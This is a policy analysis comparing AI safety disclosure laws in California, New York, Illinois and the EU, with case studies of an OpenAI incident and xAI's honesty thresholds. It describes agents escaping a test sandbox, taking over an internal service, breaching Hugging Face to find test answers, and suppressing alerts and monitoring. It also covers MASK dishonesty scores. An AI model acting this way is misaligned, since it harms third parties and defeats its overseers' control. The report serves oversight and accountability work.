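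Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. The section mentions only large developers, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under this section for failing to do so.

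A single penalty cannot exceed 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, because a developer qualifies as large only if that revenue is more than $500 million. The total could grow if a court found many violations, but the section has no rule for counting them. If monitoring was off for 14 days, for example, that might count as one violation or 14.

Companies could previously ignore their own frameworks without breaking any law, but SB 53 makes this punishable. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model is about this duty to follow the framework. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to disclose that it has broken its framework. In the earlier example, a developer whose framework promises output monitoring breaks the law by switching the monitoring off for two weeks, but it doesn't have to report the lapse to anyone unless a critical safety incident follows. It can also avoid violating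 the ban on false statements by saying nothing about whether monitoring was running.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, makes a related criticism in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

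### What the late amendments changed

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have made much more public. A July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as it stood that month and the amendments the committee wanted. Legislators rewrote the bill on 5 September, and the committee heard the new version six days later. Committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

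| Subject | July 2025 bill and committee proposals | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the company's website, on a schedule it set itself | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Unauthorised access to weights, or theft | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it caused death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
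| Model deceives its developer to evade controls | Reportable whenever it happened outside a test for it | Reportable if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Outside testers | Publish how much time and access they had, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could disclose | Publish the extent of their involvement |
| Release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Publish the reasoning, the decision process and the limits of the tests | No specific duty |
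| Ability to shut down a model | Disclose whether the company still has it | No specific duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |

The change to internal-use assessments has attracted the most attention because it moved a category of documents out of public view. The changes on outside testers and shutdown may matter just as much for governance metrics. How long an outside tester had with a model is a figure that can be checked, and "we can still shut this model down" is a statement about operating status. The enacted law has almost nothing like either and mostly produces descriptions, which are harder to compare and easier to write favourably.

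The September version also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee's analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns". Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill had become weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. Anthropic supported the bill.

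A few changes made the law stricter. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 casualties to more than 50. The final text requires developers to comply with their frameworks, while the July bill required them only to write, implement and publish one. It also extends the ban on false statements to claims about compliance, and sets a default interval of three months for the internal-use summaries. Under the July bill, a company might have set itself a schedule of once every two years.

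### New York and Illinois

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act drops that ban and, like California's law, requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

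The amended act differs from SB 53 in three main ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office must publish annual reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also has a 72-hour deadline, and it requires developers to provide summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let a researcher's software collect the same fields from every company and detect when one is missing. The larger addition is a yearly audit. From 2028, each large developer must have an independent third party audit it and must publish a redacted version of the report. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had sought such a requirement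 in California and New York, but both states dropped it. Illinois's audits would also start two years earlier than California's would have.

The audit partly addresses the complaint that nobody verifies compliance. An auditor who asked for the monitoring logs could find the two-week gap that the company had no duty to disclose. The public might still not learn of it, because the company could argue for redacting the finding on the grounds that describing a gap in monitoring would help attackers.

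The three state laws share nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The shorter deadline of 72 hours gets reports to officials 12 days sooner, but thefts and escapes that fall outside the definition still don't have to be reported.

Other states may pass similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of it. The consulting firm KPMG (2026) suggests that the state laws could become a national standard in practice, but warns that the federal government may challenge them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, and that the Great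 American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, had not been formally introduced.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

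Under that chapter, companies report mainly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Each signatory gives the Office its safety framework and, for each model, a Safety and Security Model Report. The Model Report describes the model, the risks the company identified, its test results and its safeguards. In it, the company must also justify its decision that the remaining risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead. The July version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish similar reasoning on their websites.

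A company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report on time.

A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. Possible triggers include a serious incident or near miss, a material change in the model's capabilities, and new evidence that the original tests were unreliable. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

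The deadline for a first incident report depends on what happened. The clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

- **Two days:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **Five days:** a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out
- **Ten days:** a death
- **Fifteen days:** serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

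Companies have more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, probably because a breach or a power grid failure can spread while officials wait, and because it may take longer to establish what part a model played in someone's death. After the first report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

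Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive material from these summaries, along with anything that would weaken a safeguard if published. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. The company makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary, and outsiders who might disagree haven't seen the report. The Code does not require companies to publish their incident reports.

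Companies have had these legal duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine them, and the AI Office promised to work with signatories that had not yet met every commitment. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

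### The regimes side by side

New York and Illinois share a column in the table because their laws follow California's so closely.

| | California SB 53 | New York and Illinois: main differences | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public; reviewed yearly; changes published within 30 days | Illinois adds machine-readable summaries | Full version to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
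| Report on a new model | Public, at or before deployment | No major difference | Full Model Report to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Regular updates | Internal-use summaries to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule; confidential | No major difference | Model Reports for the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions; confidential |
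| Incident reports | To the state within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours | To the AI Office within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Not reportable | Same definition, or nearly so | Reportable within five days |
| What the public learns about incidents | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | New York's oversight office publishes annual reports | No incident reports published under the Code |
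| Independent audit | None | Illinois: yearly from 2028, redacted report published | No yearly compliance audit; outside evaluators must test most models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | New York: $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The public gets more documents under California law than under the EU Code, including companies' frameworks. The EU regulator gets more detail than California's, including the Model Report, which explains why the company thought a model safe enough to release.

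### Confidentiality or publication

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies tell a regulator more when the information won't be made public. The Model Report supports this argument, since a company could hardly publish its full test results and the exact conditions under which its safeguards would fail for attackers and rivals to read. Companies may also admit problems sooner if they can report them confidentially, because a report to an emergency office harms them less than press coverage.

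California receives less information in exchange for confidentiality. Developers confidentially send the state summaries of internal assessments, along with incident reports that need only "a short and plain statement". The public has lost access to the assessments, and the state does not receive them in full.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain why officials need such information at all. Their report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes a dilemma: governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence, under the "trust but verify" approach of the California report that inspired the law. (Singer co-wrote both reports. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined the state's Office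 of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.)

This is mostly an argument for getting information to governments, which confidential reports can do. But verification takes people and expertise as well as documents. The Carnegie report says that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, ARI's objection is a serious one, because journalists and whistleblowers do much of the verification, and they can't compare a company's conduct with confidential filings.

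John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If so, publication has to partly replace those rules. Customers can refuse to buy from a company whose framework looks weak, and rivals can point out broken promises, but neither can act on a confidential filing. Bailey's reasoning seems to support publishing more than SB 53 requires, at least for facts that buyers and critics could use.

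Publication also helps other developers. According to Matias and Zhang, after the July 2026 intrusion became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. If the intrusion had been reported confidentially, the regulator might have warned the other companies, but only if it had recognised the pattern and had the staff to follow up. An anonymised annual summary could have arrived many months too late.

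Outsiders also need some published facts to judge the regulator. In the German wiki case, the European Commission withheld the date of OpenAI's incident report. That date would have shown whether OpenAI had met its deadline, and publishing it would have revealed nothing about OpenAI's models or security.

Publishing only some parts of an incident report would resolve much of the conflict between disclosure and confidentiality. The technique a model used to get past a safeguard should stay confidential at least until the company has fixed the weakness. The company's name, the type of incident, the date of discovery and the date of the report would be little help to an attacker, and the two dates are enough to check whether the company met a 15-day deadline. Similarly, California could keep the contents of internal-use assessments secret and still publish a list of which developers filed on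 time.

California would have to change the law to name developers in its annual summary of incidents, because the summary must be anonymous. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November, so the law may well change. Meanwhile, SB 53 does not prevent developers from publishing the incident reports they file, with sensitive passages removed.

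## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: how a serious failure became public

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay in a sealed test environment, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Without being told to, the models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

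OpenAI made a public statement just two days after the alert that set off its investigation. But some OpenAI staff had seen agents getting around the company's controls in May, and the public did not learn of that until 26 August.

### What OpenAI knew and what the public knew

The middle column below comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
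|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service, and responders found that they also had administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, told the software's maker about the flaw, and resumed hacking tests | Nothing |
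| 8–13 July | OpenAI did not notice that agents were back on the internet and, from 11 July, inside Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Staff learned of Hugging Face's announcement and asked the company, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an AI agent system |
| 19–20 July | An alert on 19 July led to an investigation. On 20 July OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face and informed the company | No change |
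| 21 July | The investigation continued | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 28–29 July | The investigation continued | OpenAI added that agents had used four accounts on other services, and named its outside reviewers |
| 26 August | OpenAI was still reviewing why it had not responded earlier | OpenAI published the technical report, with the warnings of May, June and early July |

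Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI's question on 17 July suggests that it did not yet suspect one of its own models.

At least two groups of OpenAI employees had seen warnings that the leaders handling the 5 July incident needed to know about before the tests resumed. The responders on 27 June had found that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but OpenAI writes that those leaders did not know the board existed or why it mattered.

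### The first statement and the full report

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the alert on 19 July, and a reader would have concluded that the company's monitoring had worked. The statement did not mention that the tests had continued after an alert on 27 June, or that agents had taken over an internal service about two weeks before the break-in.

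OpenAI's security staff knew about the takeover by then, because they had opened an incident and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But they had linked the agents to Hugging Face only the day before, and OpenAI described its findings as preliminary. That is a fair excuse for the first statement, but a less convincing one for the updates of 28 and 29 July, which also left out the earlier warnings. The omissions had the same effect as selective disclosure, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

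Fortune (2026) reported on 21 July that OpenAI had published a post that week about other occasions when the same research model escaped its test environments. But on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions about the Hugging Face incident at a media round table, according to Fortune (2026). The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but did not say when it would publish it. Hugging Face published its own technical account about four weeks before OpenAI did.

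Both companies revised what they had first published. For example, OpenAI initially called the research model "pre-release", which made it sound like an upcoming product, and a week later explained that it was an internal prototype. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes are not a sign of failure as long as the corrections are dated, since readers can then see what each company knew and when. This seems right, and it is a reason to allow early reports to be incomplete, because a company that had to get everything right the first time would wait to publish.

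The August report is a much better disclosure. It dates events to the hour and includes figures that reflect badly on OpenAI. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). OpenAI also admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded models for the kind of rule-breaking that led to the incident.

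OpenAI's report is weakest on the company's own decisions. It does not explain why the team that saw the problem in May failed to get the message to the right people, or what the on-call staff considered on 27 June. OpenAI calls the report a technical account and says a review of its response processes is continuing. Two outside groups, METR (which evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research (which studies how to control them), published an independent report the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to assess the models' behaviour. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings while working for OpenAI's lawyers. Readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI to learn who knew what.

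The report shows how a figure on operating status could have revealed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI uses software that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already had this type of monitoring before the incident, but had concentrated it on employees' use of models for coding, not on research tests. OpenAI could therefore have truthfully said "we monitor our internal models" all along. Publishing the share of internal workloads that the monitoring covered would have let outsiders ask about the rest.

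OpenAI has since changed its rules for responding to monitors. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. When a case is serious enough to page the safety, security and research teams, it expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. The new rules would produce useful figures that OpenAI could publish without helping an attacker: how often monitors page its staff, how often staff meet the 30-minute limit and how often they pause a test.

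### Why California did not require a report

Pho reports that, in California's view, the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. This view rests mostly on the harm requirements in the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but SB 53's loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, and the break-in at a software company injured nobody. The category for theft of a model's weights also requires an injury. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the law lists as one route to catastrophe, but neither company's account describes anything close to the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the law defines as catastrophic.

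The remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, requires no injury, and the state's conclusion about it is open to argument. The law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The agents did get around controls, but it is less clear that they did so by deceiving OpenAI, since using an unapproved channel is not the same as lying about it. The event would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports the case for reporting on that point, calling the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

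The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the incident, because it included loss of control that caused financial damage, and Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion, investigate it and replace credentials. But even that version would have added little to what the public learned about the break-in. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed it publicly. A duty to report the warnings could have made more difference.

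### Investigations, other incidents and the lawsuit

In August OpenAI asked for a stronger law. The request drew suspicion because the new duties would also burden OpenAI's competitors, but that has little bearing on whether the duties are a good idea. A company that publishes its failures while its rivals stay silent faces the subpoenas and bad press alone. A common rule would remove that disadvantage, which would benefit OpenAI and also give the public more information.

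In the weeks after the attack, according to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five developers on 12 November, lists further cases, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs, several advocacy groups, allege that developers were soon investigating thousands of such events. These are allegations, although the complaint cites press reports for the individual cases. Several of those cases came to light only because companies had gone back through old records after July.

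State officials wanted more information than OpenAI had published. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states had demanded transparency from the company. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that California had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September.

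On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, not SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law lets officials act against something that endangers the community at large. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

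Part of the case is about disclosure. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the allegation that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is accurate, even an investigator with subpoena power could not get a complete list, and the public is unlikely to get one.

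The two sides also differ on who discovered the problem. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. In its own report, OpenAI says that an internal alert came first, on 19 July, and that investigators found Hugging Face credentials the next day and contacted the company. In both accounts, OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for about a week after it began.

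California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and return money that others lost. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices would matter far more than that penalty.

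OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

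### Would a duty to report near misses have helped?

The events of May, June and early July were near misses, because agents had got past controls but nobody outside OpenAI had yet suffered a serious intrusion. The table shows when reports would have been due if the law had required developers to report whenever a model gained unauthorised internet access or took control of a company system. It applies California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, counting from when staff saw the problem. For comparison, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

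| Warning | Due within 15 days | Due within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised internet access, seen about 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
| Alert of 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| Takeover of an internal service, found 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |

Under a 15-day reporting deadline, only the May report would have been due before the break-in, while under a 72-hour deadline all three would have been. When incidents develop this quickly, the deadline may matter as much as the definition of a reportable incident.

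An early report might still have changed nothing. The people who saw the first warning would have had to recognise it as reportable and pass it to whoever files reports, and OpenAI's process failed at that step. The main benefit of a legal duty might therefore be indirect, because a company that faces a penalty for missing a report has to build an internal channel for passing such observations upwards. That channel could have brought the warnings to the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. Reports under SB 53 are also confidential, so the state would have known about the warnings, but Hugging Face and the public would not, unless an official had seen the danger and acted on it.

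The number of reports would depend heavily on what counts as a near miss. OpenAI published six cases of misalignment in September and allegedly told California about more than 80 losses of control. A lawsuit that mentions OpenAI refers to thousands of events across the industry. An official could read 80 short reports a year, but would easily miss the important ones among thousands.

A regulator could borrow OpenAI's planned triggers for internal escalation, which include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security. It could require developers to report each successful breach individually and failed attempts, which are far more common, as a quarterly rate. An increase in that rate can be a warning in itself. When OpenAI searched its records after the incident, it found that serious unauthorised communication between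 agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. However, it used monitors that it had improved after the incident, so the same figure might have looked reassuring in June, when only the earlier monitors were available.

The security objection to disclosure is strongest while a flaw remains unfixed. A public notice on 5 July that named the affected software would have pointed attackers to a weakness in a product that other companies use. OpenAI privately told the software's maker the next day, following established custom for reporting flaws, but no such custom existed for telling anyone that agents had escaped a test. OpenAI could have reported, without naming the software or the method, that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service and that the company had shut it down.

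The hardest harm to contain is the damage to companies' willingness to look for problems. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Boone reports that California's lawsuit cites both. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that searching old records for incidents and publishing the results gives prosecutors material. Silence has risks too, since California also criticizes OpenAI in the lawsuit for withholding its full list of incidents, although a developer that never searched would have no list to withhold.

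A law could reduce this problem by barring the state from using a prompt and honest near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it. The protection should cover only the report and not the conduct it describes, because otherwise a company could excuse almost any recklessness by reporting it on time. The law would also need a way to catch companies that report nothing. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could provide one. An auditor who compared a developer's reports with its internal security log would have found the incident that OpenAI's staff opened on 5 July.

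## Published safety thresholds and disputes over whether companies kept to them

Outsiders learned what had gone wrong at OpenAI before July 2026 only when the company described it. They can check more in disputes over safety thresholds, because companies publish the rule in advance and often the result too. A threshold in a safety framework may be a test score or a level of dangerous ability. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow such frameworks.

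The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that tracks changes to these policies and apparent violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the group's case against xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The article is an accuser's account and gets one important figure wrong, so the companies' own documents are worth reading alongside it.

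### xAI's 50% limit on lying

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, set the clearest threshold of the four. Its first draft framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. In the fuller version of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a criterion for deployment that a model keep "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), testers first put the model in a scenario that rewards a false answer. They then ask about the same matter in a separate, neutral setting, treat that answer as the model's belief, and compare the two answers. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. In one, the system prompt (instructions the model receives before a conversation starts)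 privately supplies some facts and encourages the model to tell the user a false story. Others ask the model to invent statistics or to finish a text that already contains a falsehood.

The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. If the model's neutral answers to a question disagree, its response can't be counted as a lie, but the question stays in the total. A model that is inconsistent on 200 of 1,000 questions and lies on 490 would have a published rate of 49%, although it lied on 61% of the 800 questions where the test could detect a lie.

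Six days after the framework, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the coding model. In its announcement, xAI said it had quietly released the model a week earlier under the codename "sonic", so some people were probably using it at about the time xAI published the limit.

xAI is accused of breaking its own rule within a week. It wrote in the card that the model is for coding and that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". But xAI also acknowledged in the card that people can use the model for general-purpose chat, which is why it ran the test. The framework has no exemption for coding models. It does have a clause allowing that the expected benefits of a particular type of release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. xAI could have invoked that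 clause, but the card doesn't mention it. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with coding agents, which act by themselves, than with chatbots.

Grok 4 Fast, a less famous release, is stronger evidence for the charge. It is a general-purpose model, so the excuse about coding does not apply. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it lied on 47% of questions when it reasoned before answering and on 63% when it did not, and xAI offered customers both modes. The card also contradicts itself. xAI first writes that telling the model to be honest in the system prompt reduces deception and that it has implemented this measure. A few paragraphs later, it writes that the deployed system prompt contains no explicit instruction to avoid deception, although the August framework had promised one.

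### What a score of 49% shows

In November 2025 xAI released Grok 4.1 with a dishonesty rate of 49% in its reasoning mode and 46% without reasoning. The model card clearly labels the 49% as a dishonesty rate, so Grok 4.1 narrowly met the threshold. Gallagher calls it an honesty rate, which would have made the model 51% dishonest and put it over the limit. The rate was still higher than the 43% for the older Grok 4. In the card, xAI nonetheless credits honesty training with reducing how often the model lies, presumably compared with the same model before that training.

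A one-point margin under the 50% limit means little, because both sampling error and the wording of the system prompt can change a model's rate by more than that. On a test of 1,000 questions, one point is about ten questions. If those questions were a random sample of all the questions one might ask, the margin of error for a model at 49% would be about three points either way, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 46% to 52%. Wording can have a much larger effect. When xAI added three sentences about truthfulness to Grok 4 Fast's system prompt, the model's rate in reasoning mode fell from 47% to 21%.

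These results do not prove that xAI tuned the model to pass. Some scores will fall just below any limit by chance, and a company determined to look compliant would be unlikely to publish scores of 63% and 71.9%. A long run of results just under the 50% limit would be suspicious, but xAI's results are scattered above and below it.

xAI's limit was based on MASK, which may not be a good measure of deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds that MASK misses deception because models often lie about something other than the single statement it checks. When a second AI model read whole transcripts, it frequently found lies in ones that MASK had labelled honest. According to the paper, this is less of a problem when researchers compare several models, since the bias affects them all. It matters most when a single model is held to a fixed pass mark. *Lies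 We Can See* (2026) compared MASK scores with how well 12 models played a game in which an impostor has to fool the other players, and does not claim that the honesty score reliably predicts skill at deceiving. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If so, the public would learn very little about the risk the limit was meant to control, even if xAI kept to it.

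The later history of the limit is at least as revealing as the 49%.

| Date | Model or document | Dishonesty rate or limit | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Risk Management Framework | Limit: below 50% | MASK |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
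| 30 December 2025 | Framework written for SB 53 | Limit: below 50% | MASK |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27% | "Modified version" of MASK |
| 30 June 2026 | New framework | No limit | None named |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Later in 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

xAI (2025) retained the limit in the framework it wrote to comply with California's law. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) then reported a large improvement on a modified test without explaining the modification. For comparison, it lists Grok 4's rate as 43%, the same as on the unmodified test, so xAI may not have retested the older model. In June, xAI (2026) replaced the numerical limit with "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) described the score as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result" and introduced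 grading that no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role.

The new grading is defensible, because a model that writes a villain's lines on request isn't lying to anyone. But xAI published no score for Grok 4.5 under the old grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall to 0.67% came from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading. Under the new grading, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* shows the rate nearly tripling from a very low base.

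xAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing evidence it already holds. For the 71.9% figure, it could publish a record from before the release showing who decided that the limit did not apply and why, along with usage data showing whether customers used the model only for coding. For the 49% figure, it would need to publish repeated runs of the test and the number of model versions and prompts it tried before it reported a result.

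### OpenAI and an "ambiguous" rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which means OpenAI considered it capable of contributing to serious cyber harm. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

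The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. According to Gallagher, OpenAI refers to "activating associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report but concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it also called the wording ambiguous. OpenAI said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the views of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

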